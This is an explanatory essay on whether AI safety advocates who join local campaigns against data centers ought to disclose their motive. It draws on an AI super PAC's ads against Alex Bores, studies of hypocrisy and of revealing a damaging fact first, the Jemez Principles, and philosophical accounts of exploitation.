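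In 1976 California's legislature banned new nuclear plants until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste permanently. Federal law left radiation safety to the federal government, so the state defended the ban on economic grounds. It argued that plants with nowhere to send their waste might have to shut down, at great cost to customers. The power companies that sued thought the state's real concern was safety. In 1983 the Supreme Court accepted the economic reason and declined to look for California's true motive, partly because it thought such inquiries were often unsatisfactory.

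A county board that may consider only local effects creates a similar situation, and an advocate can honestly work within that rule if she believes her local argument. But the justices were deciding whether a law was valid, so they had no reason to ask whether the legislators had been candid with voters. Nora's neighbors would care more about whether she had been candid with them.

### An AI super PAC attacks a candidate over deportations

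Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI companies to publish how they manage risks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. In November 2025, before the governor had signed the bill, a super PAC called Leading the Future announced that it would target his campaign for a congressional seat in Manhattan, according to *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026). A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.

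Its money came mostly from people with a stake in AI. Wright (2026), in *How Palantir and AI money is shaping the midterms*, reports that the group raised more than $50 million in the second half of 2025, including $25 million from the venture capital firm a16z and $25 million from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna. The group's founders included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, a technology company that works for defense and intelligence agencies and for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

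The group's Democratic affiliate, Think Big, attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir. In one advertisement, the narrator says that "ICE is powered by Bores' tech". In another, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026), Think Big accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars by building and selling technology for ICE and "powering their deportations". Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on its first advertisement against him in December and recorded spending $326,000 on the second in January, five months before the primary.

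Some of this was true. Bores worked at Palantir from November 2014 to March 2019, while it had a contract with ICE, and by the end he was one of a few people leading Palantir's work for the federal government. But he says he never worked on the ICE contract, and City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) confirms only that he was at the company during the contract. His campaign says he refused a request to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract. If his account is right, the claim that he built and sold technology for ICE was false, and "Bores' tech" was misleading. His lawyers wrote a letter calling the advertisement's statements "false and defamatory", but Think Big kept running it.

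A voter who was angry about deportations could also reasonably ask why Bores had stayed at Palantir so long, whoever raised the subject. People inside and outside the company had been objecting to its ICE contract well before he left, and he had found another job before he resigned. In a 2022 interview he said he quit when Palantir decided to renew the contract without safeguards he had recommended. The renewal came in August 2019, five months after he left, though his campaign says he had expected it. The president of Arc of Justice, a civil rights group, also criticized Bores's work at Palantir, and didn't answer when a reporter asked whether he was working with another candidate or a PAC.

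Leading the Future didn't hide its interest in AI from reporters. Josh Vlasto, who works with it and with Think Big, defended the attack by demanding that Bores disclose everything about his work at Palantir. In the same statement, he complained that Bores was pushing AI legislation to please "ideologically motivated doomer supporters". Another strategist told Wright that the group wanted to avoid stunting innovation. But a voter who saw only the advertisement would have thought the sponsor was worried about ICE.

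The sponsors probably changed the subject because an advertisement attacking Bores for the RAISE Act might have won him votes. In a June 2025 poll that Janssen cites, 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the act. AI safety advocates have a similar incentive to change the subject, because extinction ranked last in the message tests.

Bores replied that the sponsors were hypocrites who had profited from Palantir's work with ICE and were using the money to attack him. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to the network's Republican affiliate, not to Think Big. City & State called this a technical distinction that might not soften the charge. The accusation is stronger than a complaint about an unstated motive, because it means one of the network's backers made money from the conduct the advertisement condemned.

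Once the sponsors' identity was known, their spending became an argument for Bores. Wimbish (2026) reports in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* that a new group, Guardrails Alliance, raised $5 million and bought advertisements for Bores in June. It planned to tell people who already disliked AI where the industry was spending its money. Bores had made the attacks part of his appeal. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, he wrote that his victory would show other politicians that they could survive this kind of spending.

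Bores lost the primary on June 23, 2026, to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* describes Bores as Lasher's main rival and puts super PAC spending on the race at $27 million. Governor Kathy Hochul and Jerrold Nadler, who was giving up the seat after 34 years, both supported Lasher, so the result doesn't show whether the advertisements worked or whether exposing their sponsors helped Bores.

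Bores also had well-funded support. Public First Action, a super PAC that supports AI regulation and received $20 million from the AI company Anthropic, spent $10 million on his side of the race, while Leading the Future spent over $7 million against him. Leading the Future blamed "Anthropic and its allies" for starting the contest and said they had spent $21 million through five groups. Voters who learned this might have concluded that two factions of the AI industry were fighting over who would write the rules. Public First at least campaigns openly for regulation, so anyone who looks it up can see why it wanted Bores to win.

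Nora's speech about electric bills would be less objectionable than Think Big's advertisement for two reasons, even if she kept quiet about AI. She believes her neighbors' bills may go up. If the board rejects the campus, the neighbors also get what they asked for, because they won't have to pay for the new line. By contrast, most of Bores's competitors also wanted to abolish ICE, so voters who abandoned him over deportations would probably have gained little on that issue, while the sponsors would have got rid of a politician who regulates AI.

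### Why people dislike hypocrites

The most relevant experiments on hidden reasons are about hypocrisy. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) proposes that condemning bad behavior signals that the speaker behaves well. On this theory, people dislike hypocrites because their false signal has given them a good reputation they don't deserve.

The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* summarizes five studies. In the first, 619 people read online about four possible wrongs, including an athlete taking performance-enhancing drugs and a student cheating on a take-home exam. The researchers varied whether the character participants later judged was the one who condemned the behavior, and whether participants knew how that character really behaved. Participants thought better of the character for condemning the behavior,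 but only if they didn't know how the character behaved.

In the second study, condemning a wrong improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that". In the third, participants judged people who illegally downloaded music, and thought less of a downloader who had condemned the practice than of one who had simply lied about doing it.

The fourth study is the most useful for deciding whether to admit a motive. It included "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behavior but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Participants thought them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet about it. The admission removed the extra dislike caused by hypocrisy, but not the dislike of the behavior itself. In the last study, confessing to a different, equally serious wrong did not improve participants' opinion of a hypocrite.

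An AI safety advocate with an unstated motive usually isn't a hypocrite in this sense. Nora, for example, doesn't condemn anything she does herself. But if she speaks only about bills, people might think bills are her main concern and trust her as a neighbor who shares their worries. If that trust works like the reputation in the experiments, she would lose it when the truth came out, and admitting her motive in advance would prevent much of the damage. Other admissions, such as telling the board that she lives in the next county, probably wouldn't, because they don't correct its impression of why she came.

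The findings apply more directly to advocates who accuse AI companies of dishonesty. Many of them say that executives publicly play down the dangers of their products. If one of these advocates then misleads a county board about water, she is doing what she condemns, and she has gained some of her reputation by condemning it. Jordan and colleagues' results suggest that people would resent her more than someone who misled them but had never mentioned honesty. Leahy and Gabe face this risk more than most, because they have told others in their field that hiding a belief is a lie.

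Being open doesn't always help, however. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, researchers who study moral stances conclude that hypocrisy hurts a person's reputation but that admitting to "moral nuance" hurts it more. They cite 2023 work on honesty by Huppert and colleagues, in which a person who says lying is sometimes acceptable may be judged more harshly than one who condemns all lying and then lies.

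Huppert and colleagues' finding matters for an advocate who signs a letter she partly disbelieves. If she admits, "I know the sentence about the wells is wrong, but I thought the vote was important enough to sign anyway," she is being candid, but she is also telling people that she will put her name to falsehoods when the stakes are high enough. They may trust her less than if she had said nothing. She could avoid the problem by not signing. The finding gives her much less reason to hide her fear of extinction, because that fear is a motive and not a flexible attitude to honesty.

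Psychologists also disagree about whether false signals fully explain why people object to hypocrisy. *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy* contrasts Jordan and colleagues' theory with another, that people object when someone enjoys moral benefits they haven't earned, such as feeling more virtuous than their behavior merits. Under the second theory, a person can seem hypocritical without deceiving anyone, for example by using private good deeds to feel less guilty about bad behavior in public. The paper tests this idea in seven experiments.

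If this second theory is right, disclosure will not satisfy everyone. A donor might make a fortune from AI companies, give some of it to campaigns against data centers and disclose both facts. He would not be sending a false signal, but his neighbors could still think he was buying a clear conscience with the profits from what he opposed.

*The Function of Hypocrisy Norms*, a philosophy paper, argues that norms against hypocrisy exist because a society needs reliable moral signals. This may explain why people care about hypocrisy even when it does them no harm. It also fits the worry that one advocate's deception would hurt others. If residents learned that several people who spoke about bills had other reasons for coming, they might start to doubt the next person who spoke about bills, including a retiree who was worried only about hers.

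### Disclosing a damaging fact first

Trial lawyers often reveal a weakness in their case before the other side can, which psychologists call *stealing thunder*. Kipling Williams and colleagues tested the tactic in 1993 with two simulated trials. In the first, 257 students read or heard one of three versions of a criminal case. One version had no damaging evidence about the defendant, in another the prosecutor revealed it, and in the third the defense lawyer revealed it before the prosecutor repeated it. In the second trial, 148 students heard a civil case with a damaging fact about an important witness. In both trials, the damaging information did less harm when the side it hurt revealed it first, apparently because jurors found that side more credible.

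The comparison supports telling people before an opponent does. If Nora's posts about extinction are public, the developer's lawyer can find them in minutes, and she would probably do better to mention them herself. But Williams and colleagues were comparing two ways for jurors to learn the same fact, and they didn't find that revealing it was better than nobody ever knowing. An advocate who was sure of not being found out could still prefer silence if she cared only about winning, so her reason to speak would have to be honesty.

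In later experiments, the tactic's benefit disappeared when the opposing lawyer told mock jurors that the other side had revealed the fact to soften its impact. A developer's lawyer could likewise say that Nora admitted her views only to seem trustworthy. That accusation would be less convincing if she had told the campaign's organizers about them months earlier, when she had nothing to gain at the hearing.

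The jurors were also hearing about something discreditable, but most residents may not see fear of advanced AI that way, since just over half of the voters in CNBC's October poll wanted companies to pause its development. Nora's neighbors might find her reason strange, but if they agreed with it, telling them would bring her support that she would never get by talking about bills alone.

### Sham grassroots groups

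Opponents of data center campaigns already say that outsiders fund the campaigns, so experiments on astroturf groups, which pose as groups of ordinary citizens, seem especially relevant. One experiment dealt with global warming, where polluting companies have a reason to set up such groups to cast doubt on the science. People who used astroturf websites became less certain about the causes of global warming and the human role in it than people who used genuine grassroots websites.

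This is evidence that sham groups can influence people, but the two kinds of website presumably made different arguments. Reading doubts about climate science may make someone less certain of it regardless of whether an oil company or a sincere neighbor wrote them, so the result does not show how much the disguise contributed. It also provides little evidence about what happens after the disguise fails, which is what an advocate with an unstated motive has to worry about.

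An experiment would fill both gaps if it gave everyone the same accurate message about electricity prices but told some people the sponsor's motive at the start and others only afterward. If the second group trusted the message less, the concealment would be the cause.

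## Outside allies in local fights: are residents being used?

Residents may feel used if they learn that an ally had another reason for joining them. Large environmental organizations in the United States faced a similar complaint in March 1990, when the SouthWest Organizing Project, a grassroots group in Albuquerque, New Mexico, wrote to ten of them, including the Sierra Club, the National Audubon Society and the Environmental Defense Fund. About 100 people signed the letter, among them clergy, professors, union activists and the governor of Isleta Pueblo.

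### The letter and the Jemez Principles

In its letter, Southwest Organizing Project (1990) accused ten environmental groups of claiming to represent people of color without answering to them, but it did not accuse them of lying about their motives. For example, the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had supported a bill for a national monument that included 13,000 acres the Pueblo of Acoma considered its ancestral land. The National Audubon Society and others opposed sheep grazing in two wildlife areas, although a Chicano-run business in one of the poorest parts of the country depended on it.

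The complaint that best fits data center campaigns was about jobs. The signers said environmentalists were helping to close or block industries that employed them, and that they themselves never had a full part in the decisions. Similarly, an outside campaigner who stops a data center doesn't lose the construction work or the tax revenue.

The signers told the ten groups to stop operating in communities of color within 60 days, until leaders from those communities made up 35 to 40 percent of the groups' staff. They also wanted the groups to disclose where they were running campaigns, and to stop raising money in those communities until the two sides had met. The signers objected to donors such as Exxon, Dow Chemical and Waste Management because they thought nobody could represent them while answering to companies that endangered them. Residents could raise the same objection to an AI safety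 group whose donors own shares in AI companies.

The letter changed what some of the groups worked on more than it changed who made their decisions. Michael Fischer, who ran the Sierra Club in 1990, told High Country News about twenty years later that he had first felt irritated and resentful, but thought the charges applied to the club. The club hired its first environmental justice organizer in 1992. By the time of the article it had twelve, with a budget of roughly 1 percent of the club's revenue. The Natural Resources Defense Council added environmental justice to its mission statement. Fred Krupp, president of the Environmental Defense Fund, praised the letter but told the magazine that the call to stop operating had ignored the fund's good relationships with local people. None of the groups that replied to the magazine claimed to have met the staffing target.

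Other activists had less success. In November 1994, people representing 400 grassroots organizations wrote to the fifteen largest environmental groups to ask for a meeting. According to Community Rights US (1994), only the Sierra Club replied, briefly and politely.

Three weeks after the 1990 letter, the SouthWest Organizing Project held a meeting of activists of color that led to the Southwest Network for Environmental & Economic Justice. In December 1996, the network hosted about forty people in Jemez, New Mexico, who agreed on six principles for working together. WE ACT's *The Jemez Principles for Democratic Organizing* (2025) reproduces them. Under these principles, organizers should include affected people in planning and staffing, build support from the bottom up, let people speak for themselves, support one another's work, treat one another justly, and live by the values they campaign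 for.

The 1990 signers had told the big groups to leave, but the Jemez participants set conditions for them to stay. Under the third principle, organizations should "clarify their roles, and who they represent". Under the fifth, decisions, strategies and the distribution of resources should be clear. The principles don't require allies to reveal every motive, but an ally who hides the fact that no settlement would satisfy her is not being clear about her strategy.

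The Sierra Club's board adopted the Jemez Principles for Democratic Organizing in 2014 (Klein, 2021). This was evidently not enough, because eight years later, in a column on the third principle, Klein (2022) warned members that many of them might not notice how they stopped people from speaking for themselves.

### When the developer makes an offer

Suppose Owen, an AI safety advocate from a city three hours away, joins the campaign against the campus in Nora's county. He reads contracts for the organizers, brings ten volunteers and donates $5,000. The organizers give him a seat on their committee. He tells them truthfully that he thinks the campus is a bad idea, but he doesn't mention AI.

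After a few months the developer makes an offer. It will cool the campus with treated wastewater instead of drawing on the county's supply, pay for the transmission line, and guarantee that the campus won't raise household bills. In return, the campaign must drop its opposition. Many of the neighbors would get what they asked for, but Owen would get nothing, because the campus would hold as many AI chips as before.

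A made-up example shows how far their interests can diverge. Suppose the campus would save each household $100 a year in taxes, and the transmission line would add $60 a year to its electric bill if the developer didn't pay for the line. Without Owen's help, the board would have approved the campus with no guarantee, and each household would have come out $40 a year ahead. With the offer he helped win, each household would come out $100 a year ahead.

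Suppose that if the campaign refuses, the board is equally likely to reject the campus or to approve it without the guarantee. A household would gain nothing from a rejection and $40 from an approval, or $20 on average. That is less than it would have gained if Owen had stayed at home.

This calculation leaves out noise, traffic and the loss of farmland. A household that would pay more than $160 a year to avoid them should refuse the offer, and one that would pay less should accept it. So the neighbors would disagree with each other, while Owen would want to refuse whatever they thought.

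### Exploitation that benefits both sides

Owen could say that he can't be exploiting people who are better off because of him. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer is known for arguing that people can be exploited even when they benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), which he originally wrote, defines exploiting people as taking unfair advantage of them, and distinguishes harmful exploitation from the kind that leaves both sides better off. In John Locke's example of the second kind, a merchant who usually sells anchors for 100 pounds charges 5,000 to the captain of a ship in distress. The captain would rather pay than lose his ship, but Locke thought the price unjust.

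Wertheimer judged such a bargain by comparing its price with the price in a competitive market, where the captain could have bought his anchor from someone else. Volunteers have no market price, but we can ask what terms the organizers would have set if they had known Owen's aim and could have found the same help elsewhere. They would probably have accepted his work and money but kept him out of any decision about a settlement. If he has a vote on the offer only because they don't know his aim, he has better terms than he could have got openly, which would be unfair even if every household got its $100.

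If Owen persuades the committee to refuse the offer, he also harms the households that should have accepted it. So whether he exploits them in the harmful sense depends on what he does once the offer arrives, and he may not have thought about that when he joined.

Owen has a better defense, which Wertheimer called the *nonworseness claim*. The claim is that an arrangement that benefits both sides, and that both agree to, can't be worse than staying home. Owen had no duty to help this county, and nobody blames the AI safety advocates who stay away, as most do. The defense would work if he told his neighbors on the committee that he will reject every offer, and they still wanted his help judging this one. So far, they have only agreed to accept help from someone they thought wanted what they wanted.

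Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, offers a rival account, in which exploiting people means using them by taking advantage of a vulnerability. Wood doesn't think this is wrong by definition, though he thinks people find it shameful to do and degrading to suffer. On this view it matters how badly the campaign needs Owen, because a group about to miss a filing deadline may be less likely than one with plenty of lawyers to ask a new volunteer why he has come.

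### Using people merely as means

Immanuel Kant said that we must never treat people *merely* as means. "Merely" matters because people often use one another without doing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* gives the example of customers and waiters: waiters use customers to earn tips, and customers use waiters to get a meal. Kant's example of wrongful use is a man who borrows money with a false promise to repay it. Kant argued that the lender cannot share the purpose of this action, though philosophers disagree about what he meant by "cannot".

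In Christine Korsgaard's interpretation, the borrower hides his purpose, so the lender cannot choose whether to contribute to it. Owen wants to stop the campus, which everyone on the committee knows, and he ultimately wants humanity to survive, which his neighbors presumably want too. But he hides a third purpose, to keep computing power away from AI companies even after the developer has dealt with the residents' complaints. Before the offer, the neighbors serve that purpose only by doing what they would have done anyway. If they refuse the offer on his advice, they give up its benefits and serve a purpose they had no chance to choose.

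A counterexample suggests that Korsgaard's test is too strict. Some men lost in the mountains see a hiker who knows the way down. Out of embarrassment, they follow him without letting him notice. They have prevented him from choosing whether to help, but it is hard to believe that they have wronged him. One fix is to apply the test only to choices the person has a right to make.

If Owen only sat in the audience at hearings that residents had organized, he would be like the young men. The hiker takes his usual route and loses nothing. But Owen sits on the committee, so he helps choose the route. If the young men had joined the hiker and talked him into a longer path because it led to their car, without telling him why, the hiker would have had good reason to complain.

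On another interpretation, the lender cannot share the borrower's purpose because he wants his money back for other things, so sharing it would be irrational. Some of Owen's neighbors are in much the same position. A woman who cares only about her bills, her water and her taxes can't sensibly keep fighting a data center campus that would lower her taxes without affecting her bills or water. Owen could keep her in the campaign only by making her doubt the guarantee.

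Her doubts might be justified. The guarantee might expire after five years, or the company that signed it might have no assets of its own, and Owen would help his neighbors by pointing this out. But if he would keep finding faults until the developer gave up, he should tell his neighbors, so that they can judge his criticisms with that in mind. If they accept the offer anyway, he can resign from the committee and oppose the campus in his own name.

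### Whether real residents would take the offer

Some evidence suggests that the promises in this example would satisfy fewer people than a developer might hope. Applied Digital plans a $3.2 billion data center in Brookwood, Alabama, a town of about 2,500. Its representative told a town hall that the project won't raise utility rates or send toxic wastewater into the creek. Marketplace's *Data center opposition is forging unlikely bipartisan alliances in Alabama* (2026) reports that residents from both parties still object. One of them, Thatcher Rotenberry, worries about noise, heat and air pollution next to his old middle school.

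In Holyoke, Massachusetts, residents stopped a small data center that, on paper, wouldn't have had much effect on electricity prices or the environment. NEPM's *Behind the data center backlash, anxiety about AI* (2026) describes distrust of AI and its industry there, and quotes a speaker at a council meeting who said data centers power "the things in society that are breaking us apart". New Brunswick, New Jersey, rejected a 27,000-square-foot project less than two weeks after it became public, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). The council restored the city's original plan for a park on the site, so residents had a local reason too.

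Recycled water and closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water, also don't resolve some environmental objections. Closed-loop systems need extra electricity and use chemicals that can leak, according to *Trump Calls Opposition to AI Data Centers a Mistake* (2026), an opinion article in the Santa Barbara Independent.

Guarantees on electricity bills do appeal to many people, however. In July the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 52 to 0 for legislation to make large data centers pay for their own grid upgrades. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposed Alex Bores, says in Truthout's *At Least 39 Data Center Measures Will Be on the Ballot* that voters want the jobs and revenue as long as somebody deals with the drawbacks. He has an interest in saying so, but he may be right about some voters.

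If most of Owen's neighbors distrust AI as the people in Holyoke do, they may refuse the offer without his help, and he would have had little reason to hide his motive. The offer is a hard test of his honesty only where residents would accept it.

### Why residents might not care

The best defense of Owen is that a campaign needs people who can do the work, and their reasons for joining don't affect how well they do it. Local groups often start with very little. *How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* (Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 people in local fights, many of whom had never tried to influence their government before. One described facing "nine lawyers on the other side". Another said it felt like fighting a giant with cardboard swords. A volunteer who can read a contract is valuable to people in that position, whatever his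 motives.

National groups came late to many of these fights. In *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026), Michél Legendre of the Dogwood Alliance, which protects Southern forests, says the speed and scale of the projects caught many organizations "flat-footed" and left communities to do the first organizing themselves. Residents may reasonably welcome anyone who joins them.

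Residents also work with people they disagree with. Rotenberry, who works for a Democratic congressional campaign, is allied in Brookwood with Rachael Schaffer, who calls herself pretty conservative. He told Marketplace that they just see "a different legislative fix", and both know about this difference.

Climate groups have a cause of their own too. The subheading of *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) describes a stalled climate movement "finding new energy in local fights". In Seattle, the climate group 350 Seattle helped to hold panel discussions on data centers before anyone had announced a large project there, and at first thought of helping communities elsewhere in the state. Residents can easily see why a climate group dislikes gas turbines, but they have no such clue to the motives of an AI safety advocate who volunteers as an individual.

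If the neighbors don't care why Owen came, he loses nothing by telling them. His silence matters only if some of them would care, and those people would want to know before giving him a vote. Word could reach the developer, but that risk is a reason to tell the committee in private. The earlier argument for staying silent at a public hearing doesn't apply to people who make decisions with him.

It is harder to predict how organizers would react. They have said a lot in public about developers and local officials, but little about allies who fear extinction. Some would probably welcome Owen. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says in NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026) that the opposition reflects fears that AI will take jobs or even eliminate humanity. Weisberger's *The newest bipartisan issue* (2026) reports that Florida residents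 who want to ban data centers from Hernando County held a protest in July as part of Humans First's nationwide campaign. They evidently found the campaign useful, though this doesn't show that they knew AI safety advocates had started Humans First.

Others could be wary. Some of the people Totoni and colleagues interviewed complained about executives "hyping up this whole AI superintelligence". To them, an ally who says superintelligence could kill everyone might sound as if he believed the industry's advertising. Owen would need to explain himself, and he might lose a few allies, but only those whose support depended on not knowing what he thought.

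Outsiders can also bring trouble. Last summer, officials in Tyrone Township, Michigan, received abusive messages from across the country after a video showed them refusing to say whether they had signed nondisclosure agreements. Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* reports that the township had no data center in development and already had a moratorium. Its supervisor said the messages had made public employees fearful. Nothing suggests that AI safety advocates sent them, but an ally who lives elsewhere and helps a local dispute go viral can leave residents to deal with the consequences.

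### Accusations that outsiders drive the opposition

The industry and its supporters have said for much of 2026 that the opposition isn't really local. In June, pro-AI groups accused China and its proxies of using social media to stir it up. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* lists their evidence: posts from accounts based in South Asia, Africa and Poland, and two Facebook pages run from Bangladesh, "Indiana Life" and "Kansas Life". "Indiana Life" has 44,000 followers and has repeatedly posted warnings that data centers will harm the state.

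The pages from Bangladesh are evidence that someone is posing as a local, but not that China is paying for them, since people also run such pages for advertising money. Several of the other posts repeated American news reports. The groups admitted they couldn't say how many posts came from China or its proxies, and people in the AI industry acknowledged that China wasn't the only cause of public hostility. Even so, a group that opposes regulating data centers asked the congressional intelligence committees to investigate. Kevin O'Leary, the television personality backing a 40,000-acre project in Utah, has also accused China of spreading misinformation about the project.

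Other critics focus on funding. Amuse on X's *Follow the Money* cites a report that foreign billionaires gave more than $39 million to groups that now oppose data centers and the energy systems behind them. It also treats it as suspicious that only 107 days passed between Food & Water Watch's first letter to Congress and the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill.

The grants he lists include $150,000 to the Sierra Club Foundation and about $1.3 million to the education fund of Americans for Financial Reform, both from Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss's foundation. But these organizations work on many subjects, and he doesn't show that the donors gave the money to fight data centers. He also mentions a climate foundation's entire $808 million portfolio, which is very weak evidence about a zoning dispute in Indiana. He concedes that some of the donors may sincerely worry about the climate. His alternative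 to a moratorium includes reclaimed water for cooling and rules to protect household bills, which is close to what Owen's neighbors were offered.

In the best-documented case, Taylor Frazier McCollum started a petition against a $5 billion data center on the site of an abandoned mall in Landover, Maryland, and collected more than 25,000 signatures. Blaze Media's *Wise up to the socialists and communists* (2026) claims that the petition relied heavily on promotion by the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a Marxist-Leninist organization that critics link to a pro-China funding network. McCollum says the opposition is homegrown. According to a Washington Free Beacon investigation described in Meyrat's *The AI industry’s biggest mistake is treating voters like idiots* (2026), the party promoted her petition, shared her videos and put its logo on signs at demonstrations.

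The party's logo on a sign is a kind of disclosure. It shows that the party supported McCollum's campaign, but doesn't show that the party controlled it. McCollum was struggling to pay her rent when she heard about the project, and she decided at once to oppose it. Meyrat, who thinks the county made a mistake, says that elected officials suspended the permits and that telling voters they are dupes will only make them angrier.

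Organizers answer that the opposition is organic. Elena Schlossberg, an activist in Northern Virginia, told Axios that she knows this because people all over the country ask her for help. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA called talk of outside agitators "lazy and insulting" to communities with real concerns. The growth in local groups supports the organizers' claim. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the number of active groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in March 2026, across 49 states. Residents make similar charges against the other side. One person interviewed by Totoni and colleagues said that supporters of a project "get paid $150 to come and stand there".

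### How a hidden AI motive would help the accusers

The accusers claim that residents talk about water and bills while people from elsewhere use them to slow American AI. As far as anyone has shown, this is false of most opponents. But it would be true of Owen if he kept quiet and steered the committee toward refusing the offer. A reporter who found his old posts about extinction would have a real example of what the industry alleges, and the developer would have reason to suggest there were others. Schlossberg and McCollum would then have to answer for someone they had never met.

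His aim also resembles the one critics attribute to China, since both would mean fewer data centers in the United States. If Owen had explained from the start that he wants every country to slow down, including China, people could have judged that argument. The mock trials suggest that the same argument would sound much weaker as an explanation for why he hadn't mentioned his aim.

Openness also carries a risk here. The developer's lawyer could quote Owen as proof that the campaign wants to stop AI, and some listeners would believe it. The organizers could answer that they had known his views all along and that he had no vote on the settlement, but only if both were true.

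Secrecy is also among the things that anger residents most. Before the rezoning vote in Brookwood, the mayor signed a nondisclosure agreement. Rotenberry says the mayor told people at a meeting that anyone who said "data center" would have to stop speaking, and remembers the crowd responding, "Rezoning for what, Joe?" People who have spent months asking that question are unlikely to forgive an ally who also hid what a vote was for.

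### What organizers ask of allies

The Jemez Principles and the groups that learned from the 1990 letter suggest what Owen's neighbors could expect of him. Leslie Fields, who directed the Sierra Club's environmental justice program when High Country News interviewed her, said its main rule was "to work at the community's request". Robert Tohe, a Navajo organizer on her staff, thought outsiders could only support people, inform them and help them be heard. The program hired its organizers locally. Krupp says his group brings expertise to goals that communities set and doesn't speak for the communities.

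For Owen, working at the community's request would mean telling the organizers why he wants to help and who pays him before he accepts a role. Totoni and colleagues found that successful groups usually build trust in person and then plan in private chats that their opponents can't see. If he waited until he was in those chats, he would already know things that the organizers would have told only to someone they thought shared their aims.

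He should also let residents speak at hearings instead of presenting himself as one of them, and stay out of the vote on a settlement. If his money pays for the campaign's lawyer, he should promise it for a fixed period, whether or not the residents accept an offer. Otherwise he could still influence the vote, because everyone would know that the campaign would lose its lawyer if he left.

These practices are harder to follow when the community is divided. In September 2009 the Hopi Tribal Council voted unanimously for a symbolic ban on the Sierra Club and three other environmental groups, which it blamed for helping to close a power plant that bought the tribe's coal. The president of the Navajo Nation supported the ban. But many leaders of the campaign against coal were Hopi or Navajo, so the club could say community members had asked for its help, even though the elected council told it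 to leave.

Owen would be in the same position after the developer's offer, because some households would want to refuse it. He could support those neighbors and say truthfully that residents had asked him to stay. They would have the right to keep fighting, and he would have the right to help them. But he would have chosen them because they agreed with him, so he shouldn't call them "the community". He should also tell them that he would have stayed even if they had all wanted to accept.
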